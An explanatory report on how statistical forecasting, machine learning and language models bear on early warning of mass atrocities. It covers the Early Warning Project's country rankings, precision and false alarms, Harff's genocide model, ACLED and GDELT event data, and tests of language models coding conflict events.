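# Will advanced AI strengthen or weaken early warning of mass atrocities?

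## What early warning of mass atrocities involves

Early warning of mass atrocities means foreseeing large-scale violence against civilians, noticing preparations for it, and alerting people who could stop it in time. Research projects, United Nations offices, governments, human rights groups and journalists take part. People do much of the work by reading reports and talking to witnesses. Researchers have also used statistical models to rank countries by risk for more than a decade, and they now add machine learning, satellite images and language models. Software that fabricates convincing photographs and videos is now widely used too, and it gives perpetrators a new way to deny what they have done.

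### Mass atrocity, mass killing and genocide

A mass atrocity is large-scale, systematic violence against civilians, whether or not it meets the legal definition of genocide. "Mass killing" is narrower, and researchers can count it. The Early Warning Project, a joint initiative of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, gives its current definition in its 2025–26 ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*. A mass killing occurs when armed groups in a country deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians there within 12 months, targeting them as part of a group. The definition excludes an army's killing of civilians across a border because the project thinks it can forecast killings within a country more reliably.

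The 1948 Genocide Convention, as quoted in UN News' *Global atrocity risks rising, warns new UN adviser on genocide prevention* (2025), legally defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, inflicting conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children elsewhere. The definition sets no minimum death toll, and some of the acts need not kill anyone. Courts may take years to decide whether the perpetrator had the required intent. Forecasters need an event that can be dated and counted soon after it happens, and mass killing comes closer to that than genocide does.

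UN officials mostly use the term "atrocity crimes". In *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), the UN Secretary-General uses it for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, although ethnic cleansing is not a separate crime in law.

### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Events in Sudan show how risk assessment, detection, verification and early warning differ. In December 2024 the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) put the chance of a new mass killing in Sudan during 2024 or 2025 at more than one in ten. Mass killing was already under way there, so the figure referred to a further episode, with a different perpetrator or group of victims. This was a risk assessment, which covered the whole country over two years and used data only up to the end of 2023.

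At the end of October 2025, reports and videos began to circulate online of apparent war crimes by the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that had just captured the city of El Fasher. Detection meant noticing this material, and verification meant establishing that a particular clip was authentic and showed what its poster claimed.

In early November Chaloka Beyani, the UN's Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide, said he would send an advisory to the Secretary-General, the Security Council and the wider UN system. He explained in UN News' *Genocide prevention expert raises alarm over alleged Sudan atrocity crimes* (2025) that an alarm from his office means "the threshold is about to be crossed". This was an early warning, an alert to people who could act on a particular danger. It came after the first footage, as early warnings commonly do, because an attack in one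 town is a sign of danger for the next.

### The chain from estimate to response

In outline, the work has five steps: estimate the risk, watch for signs, verify them, inform decision-makers, respond. Different people do each.

Research projects produce most of the numerical risk estimates. UN analysts rely more on a checklist, the Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes (2014). The Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022) lists its 14 risk factors. Eight, such as the capacity to commit atrocities, are common to all the crimes, and six are specific to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Each factor has indicators, which are concrete signs for analysts to look for. Analysts make the assessment themselves, without a formula to turn their answers into a probability.

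People on the ground mostly do the work of watching for signs. Beyani's office is small and has no field staff. He told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's podcast *Expert Voices on Atrocity Prevention* (2026) that his office depends on the UN's resident coordinators, who are senior officials posted in more than 100 countries, and on local civil society. Sudanese groups, some working from Kenya, send it information it could not otherwise get. Journalists and human rights organisations also watch for signs, increasingly through satellite images and social media.

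Human rights groups, news organisations and UN fact-finding missions do most of the verifying. Beyani describes how this worked in Rwanda, before smartphones. From about April 1994, staff of the aid organisation Oxfam reported mass killings of Tutsis to headquarters and asked whether they could call it genocide. Headquarters asked for evidence. Beyani, then a member of Oxfam's board, examined it and concluded that they could. Oxfam sent him to Rwanda around July to verify the facts, but by then most of the killing was over. Verification helps prevent false warnings, but the people in danger may not have time to wait for it.

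At the UN, the Special Adviser's office sends the Secretary-General an advisory note that lists the indicators, the risks and the action it recommends. The Secretary-General may act on the note or pass it to the Security Council. Beyani has escalated both Sudan and South Sudan in this way. He seldom speaks publicly, because under the office's mandate the adviser is to leave the Secretary-General time to act. Before he makes a public statement, he shares the text with other UN departments. Governments dislike hearing from him at all, and he said on the podcast that "the very title of the office is threatening". Outsiders therefore cannot conclude from the lack of a public warning that nobody gave one.

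The state where the danger is has the first duty to respond. Other governments can mediate, send aid, impose sanctions or support peacekeepers. The Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. On Sudan, Beyani and his African Union counterpart, Adama Dieng, called for an end to the fighting and a humanitarian corridor to let civilians out and aid in, but they had no power to bring about either.

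The Secretary-General compares early warning systems, in some respects, to public health programmes, which have long linked warning to prevention with concrete results. The comparison is limited because the people causing an atrocity can hide and deny it, and where they are the government, they also control the national response. The United Nations report acknowledges that the international community has "too often" failed to prevent these crimes or protect the people at risk.

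### Machine learning, language models and image generators

People use "AI" loosely for several kinds of tool, which fail in different ways. In ordinary statistics, an analyst chooses a set of factors, such as population size or recent coups, and a type of formula to combine them. A computer then finds the weights that best fit past cases. In machine learning, the computer does more of the work. The program predicts the answer for an example whose answer the developers already know, measures the error, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, it may pick up patterns that nobody specified, such as the combination of colour and texture that marks a burnt village in a satellite image. The developers test it on examples left out of training, because a program can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. The two approaches overlap.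 The Early Warning Project's ranking, for instance, comes from a standard statistical technique that automatically selects the useful factors.

A language model is a machine-learning system trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so that it can translate, summarise, answer questions and extract facts from documents. Many current models also interpret images. Language models are attractive for early warning because they can read thousands of pages of testimony and fill in a table of who attacked whom, where and when. They can also add an incident that appears on none of those pages, in a row that looks just like the accurate ones.

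Image generators produce pictures from written descriptions. In one common method, called diffusion, developers add random speckle to millions of captioned photographs and train a program to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure speckle and removes it step by step, guided by the description. The finished image resembles the training photographs but does not record a real event. Similar techniques produce video and sound. Images, video and sound made in these ways are called synthetic media.

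### Base rates and false alarms

The base rate is how often something happens overall, before anyone looks at the particular case. For mass killing it is very low. About 1.4 percent of countries see a new one in an average year, by the Early Warning Project's count, or roughly two countries. A forecaster who said "no" for every country every year would be right 98.6 percent of the time and would be useless. Overall accuracy is thus a poor measure here, and researchers use two others:

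- Precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms
- Recall = correct alarms ÷ all real events

A false alarm is an alarm with no event behind it, and it lowers precision. A missed event lowers recall.

By the project's own figures, its recall is much higher than its precision. In tests on past years, about two of every three countries that went on to suffer a new mass killing were among the 30 it ranked highest. If we treat that list as 30 alarms, recall is about 67 percent. An onset rate of 1.4 percent a year across the 168 ranked countries means 2.35 onsets a year, of which the list would catch about 1.6. Precision for a single year is therefore 1.6 ÷ 30, or about 5 percent, and about 28 of the 30 alarms are false. Thirty countries drawn at random would do much worse, with a recall of 18 percent and a precision of 1.4 percent.

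Shortening the list of countries reduces false alarms but misses more killings. A list of all 168 countries would miss none, but it wouldn't show which were most at risk. The right length depends on the response an alarm triggers, since a false alarm that leads to an evacuation is far more disruptive than one that takes up a few weeks of an analyst's time. Warnings that lead to successful prevention are also counted as false alarms.

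Two summary measures are common in this field, the F1 score and the AUC. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. For the list of 30, it is about 0.1 out of 1. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen real event above a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because the AUC does not depend on how rare the events are, a model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms.

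A high rank also doesn't mean that a mass killing is likely. The December 2025 assessment ranked India fourth in the world but gave it a 7.5 percent chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026, as The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported.

### Three answers to the question

People in the field disagree about what AI will do to early warning, partly because they are looking at different steps of the chain.

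Forecasters, along with some UN and human rights bodies, expect AI to improve forecasting and monitoring. Simon Angus, who leads a forecasting project with the UN human rights office, hopes to offer a "credible, few-week ahead view of likely human rights risk spikes", according to Monash University's *Using AI to prevent human rights abuse*. His team plans to have language models extract specific violations from UN reports, then train forecasting models on the results to look one week or four weeks ahead. The project is still in development and has no track record. VIEWS, a machine-learning system that forecasts deaths in armed conflict, has been running for longer. Håvard Hegre, who leads it, told the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) that its forecasts give governments, the UN and aid organisations "a stronger basis for early planning".

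The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, is launching a Human Rights Data Exchange to bring together records of violations scattered across different bodies and support earlier action, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) says digital technologies "can both enable and prevent mass atrocity crimes", and mentions surveillance and incitement as well as the documentation of warning signs.

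WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses and defend the footage, is more worried that real footage will be doubted. Sam Gregory, then its executive director, spoke in WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) of a "fog of doubt" that some actors have an interest in maintaining. "You just need to cast doubt", Gregory says in WITNESS's *It's getting harder but not impossible to film, verify and preserve* (2026), so a perpetrator does not have to persuade anyone that a video is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Confirming a video's location, date and source can take days, far longer than denying that it is real.

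About a third of the cases that reach WITNESS's rapid response team for deepfakes involve somebody dismissing real events or real evidence. People refer only the cases they find doubtful, so the share among all footage of atrocities could be very different. In Transformer's *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*, an article about OpenAI's video generator, WITNESS says some human rights groups have asked it to confirm in advance that their evidence is real. WITNESS believes video can still serve as evidence. It points to bystanders' videos from Minneapolis in early 2026, which contradicted official accounts of violence by federal immigration agents, and it calls the remedies achievable.

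Others hold that warnings already exist but action is missing. Naomi Kikoler, whose centre at the Holocaust Museum helps to produce the forecasts, writes in her foreword to the 2024–25 risk assessment that even where warnings went out, they "have simply not prompted enough early action". She names the Rohingya in Burma, South Sudan and Ethiopia. In *UN Human Rights Council 59*, Britain's human rights ambassador, Eleanor Sanders, called effective warning systems critical and said governments also need to act on the signs.

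The Geneva Academy's *From Signals to Action* attributes stalled UN warnings to a lack of systematic data aggregation, weak links between the human rights bodies in Geneva and the political bodies in New York, and political resistance to early intervention. Software might help aggregate the data, but on this account a better forecast would still go through the same offices to the same governments, with the same reasons not to act on it.

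## Ranking countries by risk of mass killing

Researchers who rank countries by risk look for places that resemble those where mass killing began in the past. They choose which past cases to learn from, which characteristics to compare and how far ahead to look. Barbara Harff, a political scientist at the US Naval Academy, made these choices in an influential early model of genocide risk. The Early Warning Project chose differently, and its annual ranking shows how much this approach can achieve when mass killing is so rare.

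### Harff's model of genocide risk

The Central Intelligence Agency commissioned Harff's study in 1998, in response to a Clinton administration initiative on early warning of genocide. The resulting paper, *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003), examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of these, the authorities or a rival movement committed genocide or politicide, the attempted destruction of a group because of its politics. Harff looked for what distinguished these 35 from the other 91.

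Six factors did so best: recent political upheaval, an earlier genocide in the country, a ruling elite with an exclusionary ideology, autocratic government, an elite that represented only some ethnic groups, and little foreign trade. Harff combined them by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of genocide, p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds, each x is a factor, and each b is the weight that best fits past cases. Autocracy had a weight of about 1.22, which multiplies the odds by 3.4. If a crisis would otherwise have a 20 percent risk of genocide, autocratic government would raise that risk to 46 percent.

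The model classified 74 percent of the 126 crises correctly. That is only slightly better than answering "no" every time, which would have been right for 91 crises, or 72 percent, but would have missed every genocide.

In *New Lessons Learned?*, Hazlett (2011) found a more basic problem: nobody could say what the model's probabilities referred to. For crises that led to genocide, Harff used data from the year before the genocide. For each of the others, she used a single year close to the start of the crisis. Her data therefore left out the earlier years of crises that later turned genocidal, which are the years a forecaster most needs to tell apart from the dangerous ones. Genocides also made up 28 percent of her cases, although fewer than 3.5 percent of years of political instability were followed by a genocide the next year. Anyone who read the results as annual forecasts would expect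 about eight times as many genocides as actually occurred.

Hazlett then refitted the model with data from the year before each crisis began. Earlier genocide and the ethnic make-up of the elite no longer helped predict the outcome. By then, advocacy groups had drawn up watchlists based partly on Harff's six factors.

### How the Early Warning Project calculates risk

The Early Warning Project uses the same kind of equation for a broader target, all mass killings rather than only genocides. The project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* gives two reasons for this choice. Genocides have been too rare for a statistical model to find reliable patterns, and counting all mass killings gives the model more examples. Disputes over the word "genocide" can also distract from prevention.

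The project covers 168 independent states with more than 500,000 people, and its records of mass killing go back to 1960. Its model uses more than 30 variables, including population, infant mortality, coup attempts in the past five years, deaths in battle, freedom of religion and bans on political parties. All come from public sources that cover nearly every country and publish regular updates. The project also tries to avoid data biased by hindsight, since an expert who knows that a massacre followed may rate the preceding year as more repressive than it seemed at the time. According to the Early Warning Project's *Data Dictionary*, killings led by non-state groups count only from 1989, so the model includes a variable that separates earlier years from later ones.

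With so many variables and so few killings, ordinary logistic regression would fit coincidences. If three of the countries that suffered mass killings happened to share some irrelevant trait, that trait could receive a large weight. The project therefore adds an "elastic-net" penalty. In its standard form, the computer chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ [α Σⱼ |bⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ bⱼ²]

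Each i is one country in one year, and N is the number of such cases. The outcome y is 1 if a mass killing began in the following period and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's probability that one would begin. The part before λ measures misfit, which grows when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The part after λ is the penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. λ sets the penalty's strength, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the weights' absolute values and their squares.

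The absolute values remove weak factors. They add λα to the penalty for each unit a weight moves from zero, so a factor that improves the fit by less than that per unit keeps a weight of exactly zero. The squares add almost nothing for tiny weights and a great deal for large ones. This limits extreme weights and spreads the weight between factors that carry much the same information, such as freedom of discussion and government censorship. Analysts usually choose λ by testing which value predicts best on cases left out of the fitting. If λ is zero, the method is ordinary logistic regression.

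The project then puts the latest year's data into the fitted equation to get a probability for each country. In *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment*, Landau describes this as "sophisticated machine-learning techniques". It is equally ordinary statistics, and it uses no language model. An earlier version was more elaborate. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, it combined a survey of experts, crowd forecasts for 17 higher-risk countries, and several algorithms. One of the algorithms was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

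The forecasts originally covered one year. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* extended the period to two years, to give governments more time to plan and because it is hard to predict exactly when a mass killing will begin.

### The December 2025 ranking

The project published its 2025–26 results on 15 December 2025, according to the Early Warning Project's *Summary Handout* (2025). The top ten were:

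| Rank, 2025–26 | Country | Rank, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burma (Myanmar) | 3 |
| 2 | Chad | 1 |
| 3 | Sudan | 2 |
| 4 | India | in the top ten |
| 5 | Burkina Faso | 6 |
| 6 | Pakistan | 4 |
| 7 | Afghanistan | 8 |
| 8 | Nigeria | outside the top ten |
| 9 | Yemen | in the top ten |
| 10 | Guinea | in the top ten |

India's estimate was 7.5 percent, or about one chance in 13 over two years. It ranked fourth, and The Wire points out that this was the highest rank among countries with no mass killing already under way. In the 2024–25 assessment, only Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan were above 10 percent, and Burma's figure was 10.1 percent. A year earlier, Landau reports, Afghanistan led the list with 6.5 percent. India's 7.5 percent would have put it first that year, so a country's rank is a poor guide to its risk without the probability.

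A country's rank can also change for reasons unrelated to events there. South Sudan rose from 86th in 2023–24 to 18th in 2024–25, although its data had hardly changed. The Early Warning Project attributes the jump to minor changes in the model, which can have large effects when the outcome is rare and there are many variables. In 2025–26 South Sudan was no longer in the top 30.

Ethiopia fell from 7th to 13th in the new ranking. Three days before the ranking came out, the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Trouble Has Horns to Hold* (2025) had warned that the north of the country was again on the brink of conflict, citing Ethiopia's five years in the top ten as one reason for alarm. A reader who saw only the new ranking might have thought the danger was receding.

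### What a place in the top 30 means

With onsets in 1.4 percent of countries a year, and two thirds of them in the top 30, the risk divides as follows:

| Group | Countries | Expected onsets per year | Chance per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 30 | 1.6 | 5% |
| All others | 138 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| Total | 168 | 2.4 | 1.4% |

A country in the top 30 is about nine times as likely as one outside it to see a new mass killing within the year, but its chance of seeing one is still only 5 percent. People who quote the ranking tend to cite whichever figure supports their argument.

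The published probabilities may be somewhat low. The average two-year estimate in the 2024–25 assessment was 1.6 percent, which implies 2.7 onsets across 168 countries, compared with 4.7 at the historical rate.

A ninefold difference in risk is enough to decide where analysts should look first. The Early Warning Project asks governments to consider whether they are paying enough attention to each country in the top 30. It also recommends detailed studies, which are too expensive to do everywhere, for the higher-risk countries. The US Global Fragility Act of 2019 lists the ranking among the sources for choosing priority countries. Surprising results can be useful too. Indonesia ranked 14th in 2023–24, which Landau says may surprise people who think of it as a large democracy, but country experts pointed to rising violence in Papua.

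A government cannot decide from the ranking how to respond to a high-risk country. The ranking does not identify the likely perpetrators or victims, or the district or month in which killing might begin. It also does not justify ignoring the other 138 countries, where one in three mass killings begins. Whether a 5 percent risk warrants a measure more expensive than analysis depends on how much the measure costs and how often it works.

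### How the forecasts for 2011–2015 turned out

The Early Warning Project's figure of two in three comes from tests on past data. Checks of published forecasts are rarer. *Genocide Forecasting*, by Goldsmith and Butcher, checks a forecast from the Atrocity Forecasting Project, on which both had worked. The project had listed the 15 countries, out of 142, that it judged most at risk of genocide or politicide between 2011 and 2015. Its statistical model resembles logistic regression but allows nonlinear effects, so risk can, for example, rise with a variable up to a point and then fall. It used 19 predictors, some that change slowly, such as infant mortality, and others that change faster, such as elections and conflict in neighbouring states.

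Because experts disagree about which events count as genocide, Goldsmith and Butcher used three standards. The first was public warnings from the UN's special advisers. The second was the scale that Genocide Watch, a non-governmental organisation, uses to place countries in stages, the ninth of which is "extermination". The third was the record of the Political Instability Task Force, a research group set up at the request of US policymakers.

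| Yardstick | Cases on the list of 15 | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN warnings | 4 of 12 | 33% | 92% | 0.86 |
| Genocide Watch | 4 of 9 | 44% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Political Instability Task Force | 1 of 2 | 50% | 90% | 0.96 |

The true-positive rate is another name for recall. The true-negative rate is the share of countries without an event that the forecasters left off their list. It is almost meaningless here, because a list of fifteen countries drawn at random from 142 would score 89 percent. The same random list would catch only 11 percent of events, so true-positive rates of 33 to 50 percent show some skill.

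The results that look best are based on the fewest cases. The task force recorded only two onsets, the Central African Republic in 2013 and Iraq in 2014. The list included the Central African Republic but missed Iraq, which gives the 50 percent figure. The AUC of 0.96 depends on where those two countries stood in the full ranking. By the task force's record, 14 of the 15 alarms were false. The UN figure is flawed because its count of four omits Burundi, which was on the list and received a UN warning in 2015. Including Burundi would make the rate 5 of 13, or 38 percent.

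The model used data only up to 2010, but the project published the list in August 2012, when the violence in Libya and Syria was already well known. The Central African Republic, which ranked first, is a better example of foresight. Goldsmith and Butcher note that the International Crisis Group, which employs country experts, began to signal serious concern about the country only after its 2013 coup.

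The two researchers also compared the list with annual forecasts by Harff and her colleague Ted Robert Gurr for 2011, 2013 and 2015. Over those three years, 7 of Harff and Gurr's 57 listings matched a UN warning from the same year, compared with 8 of 45 for the Atrocity Forecasting Project. The difference could be due to chance.

The project issued a new list of 15 countries for 2016–2020. Myanmar, which had ranked sixth on the old list, was not on it. The Early Warning Project dates the start of the Myanmar state's mass killing of Rohingya civilians to 2016.

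### What the rankings leave out

The Early Warning Project's data are old by the time it publishes its results. Most of its sources publish several months after the end of the year they describe, so the December 2025 assessment used data from 2024 and appeared when almost half of its two-year forecast period had passed. For the same reason, the previous assessment did not reflect the 2024 violence against protesters in Bangladesh or the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria that December. Users can make such updates themselves with an online tool. Bangladesh ranked 13th with a risk of 4.9 percent, but it moves to 6th with 8 percent if a user records political killings there as systematic and approved by top leaders.

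The project excludes cross-border killing, so it leaves out the killing of civilians by Russian forces in Ukraine and by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, as well as civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. The project says that leaving these cases out implies no judgement about how grave they are.

Because the ranking covers only new episodes of mass killing, it can be accurate and still give no warning of the worst killing of the year. The project counts the RSF's attacks in Darfur as a mass killing that began in 2023, so by its count the massacre in El Fasher, a city in Darfur, continued an existing episode. Sudan's place in the ranking was therefore never an estimate of the chance of that massacre. *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* (Akinwotu, 2026) reports that El Fasher pushed one-sided violence in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan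 genocide, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project that counts deaths in organised violence.

The factors in the model correlate with mass killing but do not necessarily cause it. For example, countries that have not accepted a particular protocol to the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights have a higher estimated risk, but the Early Warning Project warns that persuading them to sign would not necessarily prevent mass killing. Factors that lower the estimate are also correlates. Haiti ranked 96th in 2024–25 despite extreme gang violence, partly because the model gives countries in the Americas a lower risk. The project defends the low rank by saying that Haiti's gangs have not systematically targeted a particular group of civilians.

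### Can more powerful AI make up for too few cases?

At the average rate, there would have been perhaps 100 to 150 onsets of mass killing since 1960 for a model to learn from, while image generators learn from millions of photographs. AI can't increase the number of past cases, so it would have to help in some other way.

Newer statistical methods might get more out of the same cases. In 2011 the political scientist Jay Ulfelder, who later helped to lead the Early Warning Project, recommended replacing logistic regression with methods such as random forests. A flexible method can pick up combinations of factors that a single equation misses, but with so few cases it is also more likely to pick up coincidences. Results so far have not clearly favoured the more complex methods. In the Atrocity Forecasting Project's tests on held-out data, its original method did better than a combination of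 several techniques. The Early Warning Project tried a random forest but now uses penalised logistic regression.

Even a much more accurate model would raise many false alarms. Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, imagines 150 countries, five of which see a civil war begin each year. A model that correctly classified 80 percent of the countries where war begins and 80 percent of the rest would flag 33 countries, four of which would go to war. At 95 percent, it would flag 12, five of which would go to war. Mass killings begin less often than the civil wars in this example. With 168 countries and 2.35 onsets a year, a model with the same 95 percent accuracy would flag ten or eleven countries, two of which would see a mass killing. Its precision would be about 21 percent, four times that of the present top 30. Such a list would be a major advance for anyone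 deciding where to send a small team of investigators, but a weak basis for drastic action.

A better model would also be hard to recognise. About 12 mass killings begin every five years. A model that catches two thirds of them would be expected to catch eight, and one that catches four fifths, nine or ten, but chance can easily shift such counts by one or two. Researchers usually address this by testing models on past decades. That test is unreliable for language models, because one trained on text written after 1994 may "predict" the Rwandan genocide only because its training text describes it.

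Hindsight could also bias new data collected with language models. The Early Warning Project, for example, would like to include dangerous speech but lacks suitable records for enough countries and years. A language model could score old newspapers and broadcasts, but it might rate a speech as more dangerous because its training data covers what happened afterward. The project tries to keep this kind of bias out of its data.

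Another approach is to forecast smaller and more frequent events. Ulfelder suggests a threshold of 25 civilians killed in three months, or 100 in a year. This would supply more cases and might allow earlier intervention, if small massacres have the same precursors as large ones. But more cases do not eliminate false alarms. In *Predicting Local Violence* (2014), Blair, Blattman and Hartman used standard statistical models to forecast communal, criminal and extrajudicial violence in 242 Liberian communities. They made their forecasts for 2012 before collecting that year's data. The models predicted up to 88 percent of the violence, but with so many false alarms that overall accuracy was only 33 to 50 percent.

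The most promising use of AI may be to narrow down when a mass killing might begin. Most of the factors in these models change slowly, so the same countries stay near the top of the rankings for years. Valentino (2016), in *Triggers for Mass Killing*, examined all 32 mass killings by states that began in 1990 or later and looked for sudden events in the preceding 12 months. A new national leader had taken power in 44 percent of the cases, compared with 20 percent of ten years drawn at random from high-risk countries where no mass killing followed. Coups and first major rebel attacks preceded about half of the killings but appeared in one of the ten comparison years. Large protests were much less informative, because they were common in both groups.

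If these ratios held, a new leader would raise a 5 percent risk to about 10 percent, and a coup or first rebel attack would raise it to about 21 percent. The 21 percent figure depends on a single comparison case and could be far off. The Early Warning Project's ranking already includes part of this gain, since it counts recent coup attempts. But it counts them only once a year, and a government needs to know within days or weeks. Valentino could identify a main trigger for 29 killings, and for 27 of them he found a news report of the trigger published within a week of it. He concluded that the main practical obstacle was that researchers rarely updated their data, and suggested that software might soon extract such events from the news as they happened.

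## Turning news and social media into records of violence

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame have tried what Valentino suggested, using machine learning to search news articles from 1989 to 2017 for nine kinds of event that might trigger mass killing by a state (Henn, Sticha and colleagues, 2021, *Visualization Techniques to Enhance Automated Event Extraction*). For coups, they trained a program on 551 hand-labelled articles. The words it relied on most included the names of countries and past coup leaders, so such a program may miss a new coup whose leader is not yet famous.

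This work produces event data, which are structured records of who did what to whom, where and when. Forecasters train their models on these records, and analysts use them to see whether attacks on civilians are increasing in a particular district. Producing a record takes several steps, and each can go wrong.

### One news report, step by step

*LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a news story from Jajpur district in the Indian state of Odisha. In the story, a village council head and her husband were in critical condition after a former council head and supporters allegedly attacked them in a dispute over a pipeline.

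Recording violence starts with finding reports of it. Researchers at Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit whose records UN bodies and aid groups use, check thousands of sources in dozens of languages every week, according to ACLED's *FAQs* (2023). A change in the list of sources can look like a change in the level of violence. When ACLED added three sources for Haiti in January 2025, its event counts there rose by about 5 percent, ACLED estimates.

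**Removing duplicates.** Several newspapers may report the same attack with different details. Coders who fail to match these reports will count the attack more than once, while those who match too freely may count massacres in two neighbouring villages as a single event. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this step on 500 documents that experts had sorted into 371 events for the Global Terrorism Database. The database's existing software, which compares the words in documents, had a recall of 9 percent. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reached 66 percent, with a precision of 65 percent, and reproduced 203 of the 371 groups exactly. It did much better when it first split up news digests, which cover many events in one article. Henn and colleagues found that digests can also lead software to attach the wrong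 country or date to an event.

**Extracting the details.** The Jajpur record lists "rioters" and a former member of government as the attackers, and civilians and a serving member of government as the victims. It marks women as a target, lists zero deaths, and leaves the size of the mob blank. The coder has to infer some of this, such as that a village council head counts as a government official. The coder also needs the place and date of the attack, which may differ from the article's.

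Language models often fail to leave a field blank when a detail is missing. Most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested recognised only about a quarter of these cases and made up a detail in the rest.

**Classification.** The coder then picks the event's type from a codebook, a manual that defines each type. ACLED has six broad types: battles, violence against civilians, explosions and remote violence, protests, riots, and strategic developments. The Jajpur attack is mob violence, which ACLED treats as a kind of riot.

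**Human review.** At ACLED, researchers check their own work, a manager compares it with other records from the region, and a third person checks it for consistency across regions. ACLED also revises old records (ACLED 2023). If nobody knows who carried out an attack, coders enter an "unidentified armed group" and replace that label if, for example, a group later claims responsibility.

### ACLED and GDELT

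About 200 regional experts code ACLED's data, and their careful work takes time. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), Razakason, Racek and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every week for almost a year. More than half of events appeared within two weeks, but the rest could take months. For the week of 17 June 2024, the data showed 445 events at the end of June and 870 by late December, so an analyst using the June figure would have missed about half of them. Deadlier events tended to appear sooner and events in politically restrictive countries later. The delay in restrictive countries is a serious weakness for atrocity warning.

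GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, relies entirely on software to code events, according to *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Deng and Ning, 2021). It draws on thousands of news outlets and can cover far more articles than human coders could read. But automated datasets are notorious for duplicates, wrong locations and events that never happened, according to Gu and colleagues. A sudden rise in recorded attacks may therefore mean more attacks, or more articles about one attack. Such a rise is a reason to look more closely, but ACLED is better for measuring a trend once its records are more complete. Both datasets miss violence that nobody reports, and *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that ACLED undercounts events in countries with less media access.

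ACLED itself uses a language model to estimate the size of crowds at protests and riots from its researchers' notes. It recommends these estimates for studying large numbers of demonstrations and the notes for studying a single one.

### From dictionaries to language models

The first automatic coders, in the late 1980s, used dictionaries of noun and verb phrases. The software looked for a known actor, action and target, and assigned the matching code. This method works poorly when the same words can describe different events. In one common coding scheme, a prisoner who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who goes on hunger strike is protesting, and one who ends it is yielding.

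Language models take more account of context. ConfliBERT is a small model trained on news and reports about political conflict. It labels text but doesn't write it, and researchers must first train it on labelled examples of each task. General-purpose models such as Llama can work from instructions alone, so a researcher can paste the codebook into the prompt.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on 1,033 examples in 15 categories. The scores are F1 averaged over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

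| Coder | F1 |
|---|---|
| Dictionary-based software | 0.46 |
| Four small language models, given only category names | 0.46 |
| The same models, given a detailed codebook | 0.63 |
| A specialised system combining machine learning with hand-written rules | 0.82 |

The models were also less consistent than their accuracy scores suggest. When the researchers reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing their wording, 21 percent of the labels changed, while overall accuracy stayed at about 62 percent. Two teams using the same model and definitions could therefore report the same accuracy but publish noticeably different lists of events.

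### Tests on Nigeria and Cameroon

The most important distinction for atrocity warning is between a battle and an attack on civilians. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well language models make this distinction. Six models sorted 2,000 ACLED events from 2020 to 2024, half from Nigeria and half from Cameroon, into ACLED's six event types. Four were small general-purpose models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers had trained the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa.

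| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians, Cameroon | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 62 of 339 | 0 of 362 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 35 of 339 | 0 of 362 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 14 of 339 | 6 of 362 |
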